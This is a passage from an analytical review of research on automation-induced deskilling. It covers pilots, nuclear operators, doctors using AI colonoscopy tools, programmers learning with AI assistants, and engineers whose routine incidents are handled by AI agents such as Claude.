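Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but the difficulty came in responding to it. All five pilots who did not check another altimeter left their assigned altitude, although the cockpit had a working one. When no airspeed reading was reliable, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in refresher training did no better than the rest.

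Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session also set off more stall warnings (a correlation of 0.76). That fits the idea that people who stop following the automation become worse at sorting out its failures. But this is a correlation among only 16 people, and a false airspeed reading is hard for any pilot to handle. We don't know how pilots who had never had automatic warnings would have coped.

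### What the loss of Air France 447 can establish

Airspeed readings also failed on Air France flight 447, probably the best-known accident in this debate. In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and the crew did not recover it. All 228 people on board died. Haslbeck and colleagues cite the crash as one of two prominent disasters that indicate a lack of manual flying skill.

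French investigators recovered the flight recorders from the seabed and used them to establish when the readings failed, how the pilots moved the controls, which warnings sounded and what the crew said to each other. They also learned from training records that the two co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

That complicates the usual interpretation, because people can't lose a skill they never had. If automation contributed, it may have done so by keeping co-pilots from learning the skill. Autopilots do almost all the flying at cruising altitude, so co-pilots get little chance to learn how an aircraft handles there.

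An investigation cannot show how the same crew would have done with more manual practice. Surprise, confusing warnings and poor communication in the cockpit are also plausible explanations, and all three could have contributed. Other crews of highly automated aircraft had lost their airspeed readings at cruising altitude and kept control. In the simulator experiment, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, though only five added thrust. The Air France pilot raised the nose. So the accident shows how badly a takeover can go, but not how much automation increases the risk of a bad one.

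### Does more automation make failures worse?

To find out what automation itself does, researchers have to give people different amounts of it and then make it fail. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation (DOA) found that a higher degree improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls harder.

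The meta-analysis ranked the versions of the automation within each experiment. A version ranked higher if it did more of a given kind of work, or if it extended to a later stage of the task. The stages are collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, automation at these four stages could be an alarm, a suggested diagnosis, a recommended treatment and a pump that delivers the drug. The meta-analysis then used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to +1, to measure how closely this ranking matched a ranking of people's performance.

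Across 16 experiments, the average correlation between automation and routine performance was +0.51. In the nine experiments that measured how well people did the task by hand after the automation broke down completely, the average correlation was −0.34. The harm appeared to be much greater in experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, with a correlation of −0.90 for performance after a breakdown.

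That last result would matter a great deal for agents that choose their own fixes, such as Google's AI Operator. But only two of the six experiments that crossed the boundary measured performance after a breakdown, so the figure of −0.90 is little more than a reason to investigate further.

These experiments also did not test long-term skill decay. Most participants were students who learned a task for the experiment, used the automation for a while and then had to take over. They had little time to forget the task, so any trouble they had taking over more likely came from losing track of what the system was doing. And when the automation broke down, they went back to a task they already knew, which is less demanding than handling a surprise that nobody has prepared for.

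### The nuclear control-room studies

Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the meta-analysis does not apply to complex workplaces. Only four of its 18 experiments used participants who were not students, and in one of those four, military personnel did tasks outside their expertise. They say that the results may hold for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but that designers of power plants should not rely on them.

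Jamieson and Skraaning's own evidence comes from simulator studies of nuclear control rooms going back to 1997, which they list in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). In one experiment, licensed operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room, with their procedures automated at four levels. More automation made no significant difference to their routine performance or workload. It improved their awareness of the situation, although the lumberjack effect implies that awareness should get worse. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports a direct test of the predicted trade-off with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator, and the trade-off did not appear.

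Wickens and colleagues replied that features of the experiment's simulation, measures and results limit the conclusions it can support. In their view, it found no effect of the degree of automation but did not properly test the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning responded in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. Researchers have since begun to debate what should count as an automation failure in an experiment.

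A table in Jamieson and Skraaning's critique shows how little evidence there is about experts. It lists the four experiments that did not use students, along with the nuclear experiment on procedures. Only one of the five, a test of air traffic controllers in a medium-fidelity simulator, has a result for performance after a breakdown, and it found no significant effect. The nuclear experiment is good evidence that experts can work with more automation and still know what is going on, but it doesn't show how well they would take over if the automation failed.

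Expertise probably explains part of the difference in results. A student who loses track of a task has only a few hours of training to fall back on, while a licensed operator knows the plant and can work out what happened. But an expert who tries new automation in an experiment has not had years to forget how to work without it, so the experiment can show that today's experts cope well and still miss a decline that would take a decade.

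Some of the difference could also arise because laboratory tasks are simpler than real control rooms. In a simple task, the automation may be the main influence on performance. A control room has several operators, written procedures, alarms and many separate automatic devices, so a colleague may catch a mistake before it matters. Jamieson and Skraaning add that real plants combine so many kinds of automation that any ranking from less to more automation is guesswork. The laboratory effect could therefore be real but hard to see in a plant, where other people and equipment may compensate for it.

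Sample size is another problem. Licensed operators are scarce, and small experiments often miss real effects. If more automation lowered performance by half a standard deviation, usually considered a medium-sized effect, an experiment with two groups of eight people would have only about a 15% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. For an 80% chance, it would need about 64 people in each group. Experiments that test the same people under every condition need fewer, but they can still be too small. The meta-analysis and its critics both record a non-significant difference as no difference, so some of their zeros may be real effects that the experiments were too small to detect.

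The trade-off therefore looks real for novices doing simple tasks but unproven for experts in complex workplaces. Neither side tested experts who had to work without automation they had relied on for years. The 747 pilots are closer to that case, and they had the most trouble with the mental tasks that the automation normally handled.

### How far the findings apply to AI agents

In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers on how people work with automation and asked what the findings imply for office processes. They note that most of this research concerns people controlling physical systems, often in emergencies, so the findings can't be transferred directly to office work. They do consider skill decay relevant there.

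The most reassuring finding about pilots, that hand-eye skills last well, is the least relevant to on-call engineers, who hardly use such skills. Diagnosing a fault in an online service is much more like navigating without a map or working out which instrument is wrong, both of which pilots had trouble with. A long career may not protect senior engineers if recent practice matters as much for diagnosis as it does for flying an approach. These studies didn't test that, because they measured the effect of recent practice only on how accurately pilots flew.

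An engineer responding to a problem often has minutes or hours, and can search records or call a colleague, while a flight crew may have only seconds when an autopilot disconnects. An engineer who has lost track of the system may therefore have time to catch up before the delay does much harm. But a nurse or doctor with a deteriorating patient may have no more time than a pilot.

Other differences suggest that the pilot studies may understate the risk to engineers. A Boeing 747 handles much as it did ten years ago, but an online service may change every week, so an engineer's knowledge can go out of date even if the engineer forgets nothing. Pilots also have to pass regular checks. Those in the study by Haslbeck and colleagues had four simulator sessions a year, and some still flew outside the limits. A team that hands its incidents to an agent and has no equivalent sessions could lose its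 skills faster.

The pilots had also learned to fly by hand before they came to rely on automation. Casner and colleagues warn that their finding about hand-eye skills may no longer hold if airlines cut back on basic manual training. Engineers who join a team after an agent has taken over its incidents may never learn to resolve incidents themselves, so we can't infer from studies of experienced pilots how these engineers would cope without the agent.

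## What do studies of people working with AI show?

A doctor with decades of experience who starts using an AI tool may lose skills, while a junior programmer who learns with an AI assistant may never develop them. Researchers have studied both situations, mostly with AI that helps with a single step, such as marking a suspicious spot on a screen or answering a question about code. Agents take over much more of the work, and the evidence about them is newer and more limited.

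### Experienced doctors without their AI

The best-known evidence of decay comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the tool was on some days and off others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months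 after.

The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients, or 39 more than they did. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

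The most common objection is that the number of procedures rose at the same time, from 795 to 1,382 (including 734 with AI). In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that doctors may have missed more because they were busier and more tired. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. The study counted only diagnostic examinations, not screening, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the study's count did.

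But patients from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred.

The later examinations with AI also raise doubts. In an analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI increased the detection rate by about 8 percentage points, so the Polish doctors should have found adenomas more often with AI than they had before its introduction. They found them in only 25.3% of the later examinations with AI. Either the doctors had become so much less careful that AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

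The decline was also uneven. The adenoma detection rate of the five women among the 19 doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the shortfall in cases where an adenoma was found. The 14 men's rate fell by 2.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. People who do unusually well in one period tend to do less well in the next, regardless of what happens in between, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain why the centres with the highest initial rates declined most.

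Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that somebody with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. A careless habit could appear and disappear within days, but recovering a lost skill would take retraining. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their looking. That figure would have shown whether they were hurrying.

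Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter responding to the study, offer a more favourable interpretation that they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may pay more attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure they see the whole lining of the bowel. The study did not measure those other parts, but it found that the number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same, so the doctors may have missed mainly the less dangerous ones. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions.

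A longer study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at a single centre from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of the examination rooms had an AI detection tool. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with the tool to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that the study included 53 doctors.

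Doctors who found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the tool arrived kept improving over the three years, even in examinations without it. Doctors who started below 25% did not change significantly without the tool. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors. It also notes that the research team included developers of the tool and that none of the doctors were beginners. The editorial contrasts the result with the Polish decline, which it wrongly attributes mainly to less experienced doctors.

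"Robust" is too strong, because every doctor in the study could use the tool, so there was no comparison group. If doctors at this centre were improving anyway, through experience or better equipment, AI could have slowed their improvement without causing a visible decline.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in the same study found significantly more large adenomas and invasive cancers when they worked without the tool. They suggest that the tool may distract doctors with tiny growths, so that they miss dangerous ones. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues answer that there were few such cases, that doctors hardly need AI to find growths this large, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching did not capture. The last point is plausible, but it weakens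 their own result. If the matching missed important differences between patients, changes in the patients over three years could have hidden a decline in the doctors' performance.

In both studies, the doctors continued to do about half of their examinations without AI, so neither study can show what happens to doctors who always have it. For doctors who regularly work without it, the Japanese evidence suggests that a lasting loss of skill is unlikely, and the Polish result looks more like a change in habits or patients than a loss of skill. But both studies are observational, and a randomised trial could overturn either conclusion.

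Larger studies often do not address the question. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at hospitals for US veterans. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the sites that received an AI tool and fell slightly at the others. This is good evidence that AI helps while it is available. The reported results do not include a test of the same doctors without the tool, and an accompanying editorial warned that it could hide trainees' weaknesses until it is removed.

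### Learning with an assistant

The evidence that people fail to acquire new skills when they work with AI is stronger, because it comes from randomised experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior. All used the programming language Python at least weekly, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code whenever they asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

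The engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who hadn't. The experiment was too small to measure this gap precisely, and a rough calculation from the reported effect size suggests that the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

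The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which means finding out why code fails. The engineers without AI ran into more errors, and Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers ran the experiment, suggests that they probably got better at debugging because they had to resolve those errors themselves. This part of the result matters most for operators, who also have to work out why a system has failed. It fits Bainbridge's claim that people learn this by doing it.

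But this is an average, and results differed widely between people who used the assistant in different ways. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
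| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The seven who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the engineers without AI, and were faster than everyone except those who handed over all the work. The four who relied on the assistant for debugging scored lowest and took longest. These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more eager to learn.

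An experiment with logic puzzles came closer to showing cause and effect by varying the price of help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to put six objects in the right order by following a set of rules. Everyone began and ended with a round of puzzles without help. In the 20-minute round between, one group had no AI, one could buy hints that each revealed the correct position of one object, and one could buy the same hints at almost twice the price. The hints came from a simulated AI that never made a mistake.

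People with cheap hints asked for about twice as many as people with expensive hints, averaging 6.7 compared with 3.3. All three groups got faster at the puzzles. Between the first and last rounds, people without AI gained 1.95 correct objects per minute, those with expensive hints gained 1.66, and those with cheap hints gained 1.32. The difference between the cheap-hints and no-AI groups is weak evidence, since it passes only a lenient statistical test. In the last round, the groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-hints group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the no-AI group.

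People who spent more of the middle round working alone before asking for a hint improved more, while the number of hints they bought did not predict improvement once Wu and colleagues controlled for initial ability. Nobody was assigned to think for longer, so this is a correlation, but it fits the finding about the engineers who asked about concepts. In both experiments, using AI seems to have reduced learning mainly when the AI did people's reasoning for them.

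The design of the tool may matter as much as how people use it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with high-school students. Access to an ordinary ChatGPT interface raised marks on practice problems by 48% but lowered marks on a later exam, taken without AI, by 17%. A version that gave hints also raised practice marks, without lowering exam marks.

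### What happens over months and years

An engineer who learns little about a library in 35 minutes might pick up the rest over the following year. Researchers need to follow people for longer to find out whether such differences last.

From 2018 to 2025, Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise on problems and compete in rated contests. Yao could not see who used AI, so inferred AI use from how people practised. Somebody who submits AI-written solutions should solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem, and make fewer quick corrections after a failure.

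Yao then compared how strongly users showed this pattern with how much their contest ratings rose after the release of ChatGPT. The results differed between two groups of users:

- Most users had no record of competing in the finals of two elite contests that ban AI, one for university teams and one for school students. Among these users, a pattern one standard deviation stronger went with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or roughly 6% of the average gain.
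- Among users who had reached those finals, there was no clear relationship.

Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, filter out people who let AI do their practice for them, leaving those who use it to get more out of their practice. Among recent entrants who reached the university finals, people whose practice had shifted more towards the AI pattern tended to be on teams that solved more problems. This result comes from only 67 people and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

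The pattern may not measure AI use well. Recent entrants solved more problems at the first attempt than users who had joined before AI tools existed, but this difference was largest on fairly hard problems and absent on the easiest ones, where AI should have helped most. More of the finalists than of the other users stopped practising and dropped out of the analysis, and allowing for this could reduce the contrast between the two groups almost to nothing. Yao describes the finding as slower growth in skill, not as decay.

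Experienced people may even improve. Yao also describes a three-month experiment in which Autor and colleagues gave practising patent lawyers an AI drafting tool. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used the tool did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them scored either well or badly. Autor and colleagues think that AI helped some juniors learn faster and replaced learning for others. If so, an organisation that looked only at its juniors' average score would miss both effects.

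This experiment and the Japanese colonoscopy study both suggest that people who already have a skill can keep it while working with AI for months or years, but neither involved an agent that did the whole job. People who rely on automation more completely and for much longer may lose their skills. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had forgotten routine tasks after a decade with automated software.

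### When an agent does the work

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, compared a coding agent with a more limited assistant by asking 54 computer science students to build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe. Half had an agent that edited their files and summarised what it had done. The other half had a chatbot that gave only general examples of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Nobody told the students that a test would follow.

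The students who used the agent finished sooner and with more accurate code. But they then did worse on questions about their own code, such as what a part was for or which functions the program contained. The difference was more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider large.

Next, all the students had 20 minutes to add features to their game with only the chatbot to help. The students who had used the agent did slightly better, but they had also started with better code. When Balepur and colleagues controlled for the quality of the first version, the students who had used the agent did worse than the others.

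The students lacked an up-to-date picture of one particular system because they had not built it themselves. This differs from skill decay and non-acquisition in the usual sense, since the students had been programming for more than five years on average and did not forget how in under an hour. The experiment therefore supports the idea that an operator can lose track of a system on the first day of working with an agent.

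An agent that leaves a system in good order makes the next person's job easier, a benefit that critics of agents tend to leave out. In this experiment, that benefit roughly cancelled out the harm from poorer understanding. Whether it would do so in a real emergency probably depends on the fault. Tidy code helps somebody add a button, but it may help less if the mistake is in that code.

Reviewing the agent's work did not fully solve the problem. The seven students who approved changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through without looking. The reviewers had also scored higher on a test of background knowledge beforehand, so reviewing may not explain the whole difference. The reviewers still scored below the average for students who had used the chatbot. The experiment lasted about two hours, so it can't test Mitchell and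 colleagues' claim that overseers decline over time, but it does suggest that people who review work understand it less well than people who do it.

The students had to use an assigned agent running on a model that was already old in 2026, and the chatbot was deliberately restricted. Professional developers who pick their own tools may behave differently, and two surveys suggest how. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers compared their programming with and without AI. They reported that, with AI, they stepped through code less often with a debugger (a tool for watching a program run line by line) and lost track more often of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported finding and fixing bugs, and solving hard problems on their own, about as much as without AI.

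In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64% of respondents named skill degradation as a challenge. Yet 19 of the 20 people interviewed said they made sure they understood unfamiliar work before they handed it over. Six of them consulted documentation or other references, and 15 asked AI to explain.

These answers conflict a little. If developers still solve as many hard problems alone as they used to, they are keeping the practice that matters most, and the widespread worry about skills may be exaggerated. But people are poor judges of how often they do something, and neither survey tested anyone's skill.

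### How close these tests come to a surprise

The table lists the studies that measured how people performed without AI, or, in the agent experiment, without the agent.

| Study | People | Duration | Result | What it measured | Was there a true surprise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced doctors | 3 months before AI and 3 months after | Detection without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Possible decay | No, routine examinations |
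| Okumura and colleagues | 53 doctors, no beginners | 3 years | No decline without AI | Possible decay | No, routine examinations |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 mostly junior engineers | Just over an hour | Quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without | Non-acquisition | No, a quiz on what they had just done |
| Wu and colleagues | 124 adults | About an hour | Somewhat smaller gains with cheap hints | Non-acquisition | No, more puzzles of the same kind |
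| Yao | 10,419 competitive programmers | 8 years of records | Slower gains with AI-like practice, except among finalists | Non-acquisition | No, new problems in a familiar format |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 students | About 2 hours | Poorer understanding with an agent, similar success at extending the code | Knowledge of the system's current state | No, an unannounced but ordinary request |

None of the six studies tested how people handle a true surprise. The programming contests come closest, because contestants have to solve new problems under time pressure and can't just repeat a routine. But they know that a new problem is coming, what a solution looks like and how the judges will score it. An engineer in an unusual outage may know none of this, and may have to work out what the problem is before trying to solve it.

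People also lost the AI in an unrealistically clear-cut way. The Polish doctors knew whether the tool was on, and the engineers knew they would take the quiz without help. In a real failure, an agent may keep running but give wrong answers, and the operator has to notice before taking over. The simulated helper in the puzzle experiment was always right, so people had no reason to practise checking it.

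We can learn more about adaptive capacity from the bad results in these studies than from the good ones. People who can't diagnose an ordinary error in code they have just written are unlikely to do better with a strange one, so the weak debugging scores are a warning, at least for newcomers who let AI do the work. But people who still do a familiar task well may not cope with an unfamiliar one. Many of the 747 pilots had this problem when emergencies they had trained for took an unfamiliar form. The Japanese doctors' steady detection rate is reassuring about their ability to find adenomas, but it is very little evidence of how they would handle a complication none of them had seen before.

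Even a clear loss of one skill impairs someone's response to a surprise only if the response requires that skill. A doctor who has become slightly worse at spotting small growths may be just as good at dealing with sudden bleeding. These studies did not test whether people also get worse at things the AI never did for them, such as improvising with missing equipment or deciding which patient can wait, so they cannot show that AI reduces adaptive capacity in general.

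These studies also tested people one at a time. Slack is mostly a property of teams, and a team can make up for one member's weakness if someone else still has the skill and time to help. Individual tests don't measure this, or the opposite danger that everyone on a team has handed the same task to the same agent.

Researchers could come much closer to testing how people handle a surprise by making small changes to designs they already use. Balepur and colleagues could wait some weeks and then break the students' games instead of asking for new features. Shen and Tamkin could give their engineers a failure that involved Trio and something else they had never studied.

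## What happens to expertise and slack where agents handle routine incidents?

Software operations comes closest to a real test of the argument. At companies such as Google, agents already investigate alerts and apply some of the fixes, and engineers handle the rest. We have no good measurements yet of how these engineers cope without the agent, so most of what we know is testimony from the engineers themselves and from companies that sell incident tools or training. The evidence is somewhat better on what people need to handle an unfamiliar outage and on how they use the time agents save.

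### Diagnosing an outage nobody has seen before

In March 2017, engineers from companies including Etsy and IBM met in New York with researchers from Ohio State University. Each company's team presented a serious fault that it had contained. The group's report, SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*, is named after the snowstorm that stranded many participants.

In one case, a system was taking far too long to start, and even the simplest commands on its main server took minutes. The engineers examined the servers and the network and found nothing unusual. They switched to a backup server, which soon slowed down too. The cause was a separate program that collected log messages, the records a system keeps of its own activity. It had almost stopped accepting them, so they piled up on the main server.

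That alone would not normally have had such an effect, but the company had also installed a tool that recorded every command the engineers typed, partly for compliance and partly to help with incident reviews. Each command now hung until this tool timed out trying to write its own log message. When the engineers shut down the log collector, the server finished starting. They had not considered a cause outside the server until late in the response.

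The engineers in these cases looked widely for clues before forming any theory, a pattern that John Allspaw had also described in a 2015 study of teams resolving internet outages. Then they formed, tested and dropped several explanations in quick succession. They had sophisticated monitoring tools, but when things became confusing they typed basic commands and read the logs directly. They also weighed the risk of each possible fix, and judged that risk to be much higher when they didn't know the cause.

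Each participant had only a partial and somewhat outdated picture of the system, and every case involved a connection between components that they had not known about. One participant said that the group's skill was in updating its picture efficiently, since nobody had a good one to begin with.

The companies chose these cases themselves, and every case ended well. The cases are good evidence of what successful responders do, but they can't show which of these habits led to the good outcomes.

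### What routine incidents teach

Routine incidents could have taught the engineers much of the knowledge they used to discover that a log collector could make their commands hang, though no routine incident would have taught them that fact itself. Large systems fluctuate from moment to moment, so an engineer looking for clues needs to know what normal fluctuation looks like. It also helps to have read the same logs many times.

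The engineer Lorin Hochstein argues in *Synthesis is harder than analysis* that engineers can help more in the tougher incidents when they better understand how components interact. They can't learn this from a textbook because it depends on the messy details of their own organisation's system.

In an interview with Rootly, which sells incident-response software, the chief executive of Uptime Labs, which offers practice incidents, distinguished between knowing your own environment and knowing how technology fails in general. The first might include knowing that a small, overlooked server could stop customers from signing in. The second covers problems such as overload and saturated networks, which are similar everywhere, so it is easier to carry from one job to the next. An agent that clears routine incidents probably threatens the first kind more, because engineers have fewer other ways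 to acquire it.

Engineers also learn from postmortems. SNAFUcatchers report that people repeatedly discover in these reviews that the system did not work the way they thought. Alex Palcuie, who works on keeping Anthropic's Claude models running, used to have less experienced engineers write the postmortem for incidents in which they had played a small part, so that they would learn how the parts of the system worked together. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at a London conference in March 2026, he said that he now gives Claude the chat messages and meeting transcript and gets back a readable draft. However, Claude's drafts tend to give a single cause and lack the history of the system. His team therefore has Claude mark the points it is unsure of, and engineers must resolve them before the document counts as final.

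This division of labour could preserve some of the learning, if the engineers who resolve those points are the ones who need to learn. But *Fewer, happier incident heroes* describes a common situation in which a few long-serving engineers respond to almost every incident and few others learn enough to replace them. In such a company, an agent wouldn't reduce most engineers' practice, because they weren't handling incidents anyway.

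### Two accounts from Anthropic

Anthropic uses Claude as the first responder to failures in continuous integration, the system that automatically tests changes to its code. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, the engineer Sachin Malhotra describes a message that arrived at ten one evening, saying that about 44 tests were not running. This would once have taken an hour to investigate. Instead he asked Claude, which found that the tests had disappeared when somebody turned on a setting that morning, and that it was safe to turn the setting off again. A colleague turned it off, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the problem was gone.

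Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. It usually proposes a fix as a code change, which the on-call engineer reviews and deploys. It also keeps a file of lessons from past incidents, which it reads at the start of each investigation and adds to afterwards. Malhotra says the agent has taken over the tedious parts of his job and left him free to work on longer-term improvements.

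One of the agent's guides sets out, in 617 lines, every step Malhotra takes to investigate a certain type of fault. He made it by working through an incident with Claude and then asking Claude to write down the method. He could do this because he already knew how to investigate that type of fault. The guide will help his successors when the same type occurs, but they may not be able to produce a guide to a new type.

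Palcuie is less comfortable with the change. He asks what an engineer learns when Claude finds the error and suggests undoing a recent update, and the engineer approves the fix and it works. He thinks senior responders are good because they have suffered through past incidents and watched other people debug the system. Junior engineers may now miss out on the easier incidents, and then misjudge how to respond to a big one that the model can't resolve. He also worries about senior engineers' motivation. Small teams traditionally looked after their own systems because people woken by a fault want to fix its cause, and an agent that deals with the fault removes that incentive.

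On New Year's Eve, Claude investigated a rise in server errors and found about 200 accounts sending requests with exactly 22 images. It then traced some 4,000 accounts created in the same way and concluded it was fraud. Palcuie says he would have treated the errors as an ordinary bug, so in this case the agent noticed something an expert would have missed.

The other story concerns a cache where Claude's servers store intermediate results. When the servers lose the cache, they have to redo a lot of work, and the graphs show requests roughly doubling just as errors appear. Each time, Claude concluded that demand had risen and that Anthropic needed more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. He recognised the mistake because he had seen this outage many times in the past year, and he thinks a newcomer would have believed Claude. He expects models to keep improving, so this error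 may not last. But an engineer who has never worked through such an outage would have trouble spotting the agent's next error of the same kind.

We can't tell from either account how well anyone now performs without the agent. Malhotra was writing for a company that sells the product, and Palcuie said he had not resolved the learning problem.

### What others in the industry say

Great Circle, a consultancy that advises companies on incidents, shares Palcuie's worry. It argues that once agents do the daily deploying, tuning and troubleshooting, engineers' awareness of their systems fades before any incident starts. This can therefore happen even at a company that never uses AI during an incident.

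Its example, which predates AI, is software that adds servers when traffic rises. The software works so well that engineers stop thinking about it. One day it starts so many servers that their connection requests overwhelm the database. The new servers fail to start in time, shut down and try again, which makes the overload worse. The engineers who respond have to understand a process they have not worked with daily since the software took it over.

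J. Paul Reed manages incident response at the financial company Chime. His talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, given at a San Francisco conference in November 2025, described a company that was replacing a service written in the programming language Java with one written in Go. The new service mishandled some data, so the responders asked an AI tool to translate the relevant Java code into Go. They used AI because they did not know Go, which also made it hard for them to check the result. The code had no tests and caused a second incident. Reed estimates that this made the outage two or three times as long, though he says he can't prove it.

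The AI tool let the team go ahead without finding somebody who knew Go. It did not cause the lack of expertise, because the person who wrote the Go service had left long before. Reed thinks the person coordinating the response would probably have looked for a Go programmer if the team had said it was using AI.

A similar problem can arise even when the code's author is still there. In Maestro's *AI Fails Like We Do* (2026), Sylvain Kalache of Rootly points out that responders have always looked up who wrote the broken code and asked that person for help. Now that person may have had an AI assistant write the code and may not know how it works.

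Reed also joined people from Chime and Rootly in a discussion organised by Uptime Labs. According to InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response*, it centred on a "leftover principle", essentially Bainbridge's point that people keep the tasks nobody could automate. The speakers also warned that responders may remain responsible for decisions they no longer have the expertise to make confidently.

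Even *Avoiding the ironies of automation*, published by incident.io, which sells AI incident tools, accepts that skills fade when people stop practising them. But it concludes that responders will need AI more, because they will understand less and less of the software they look after.

The broad agreement among these people is weaker evidence than it looks. Reed, Great Circle and incident.io all start from Bainbridge's paper, and several of the speakers know one another. Great Circle and Uptime Labs also sell help with the problem they describe. All these accounts show that the problem can occur. Engineers who respond to incidents every week are well placed to notice it, but they may also be applying a familiar theory to whatever they see.

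### More incidents or fewer?

The argument depends on agents leaving engineers with fewer incidents to practise on. But Reed himself says that AI's main effect on his life so far is more incidents, because engineers are generating more code. Palcuie fears the same for the whole industry.

The Uptime Labs speakers treated the number of incidents as the number of changes multiplied by the chance that a change causes a failure. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month and 2% of them cause incidents, so its engineers handle 20 incidents. If AI triples the number of changes and the failure rate stays the same, there are 60 incidents. An agent that resolves half of them leaves 30 for the engineers, who then get more practice than before but have less time. An agent that resolves 90% leaves only six.

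An organisation could therefore be short of slack in its first years of using agents and short of practice later, when the agents have improved. Measuring only slack or only practice would be misleading.

### Coordination during an incident

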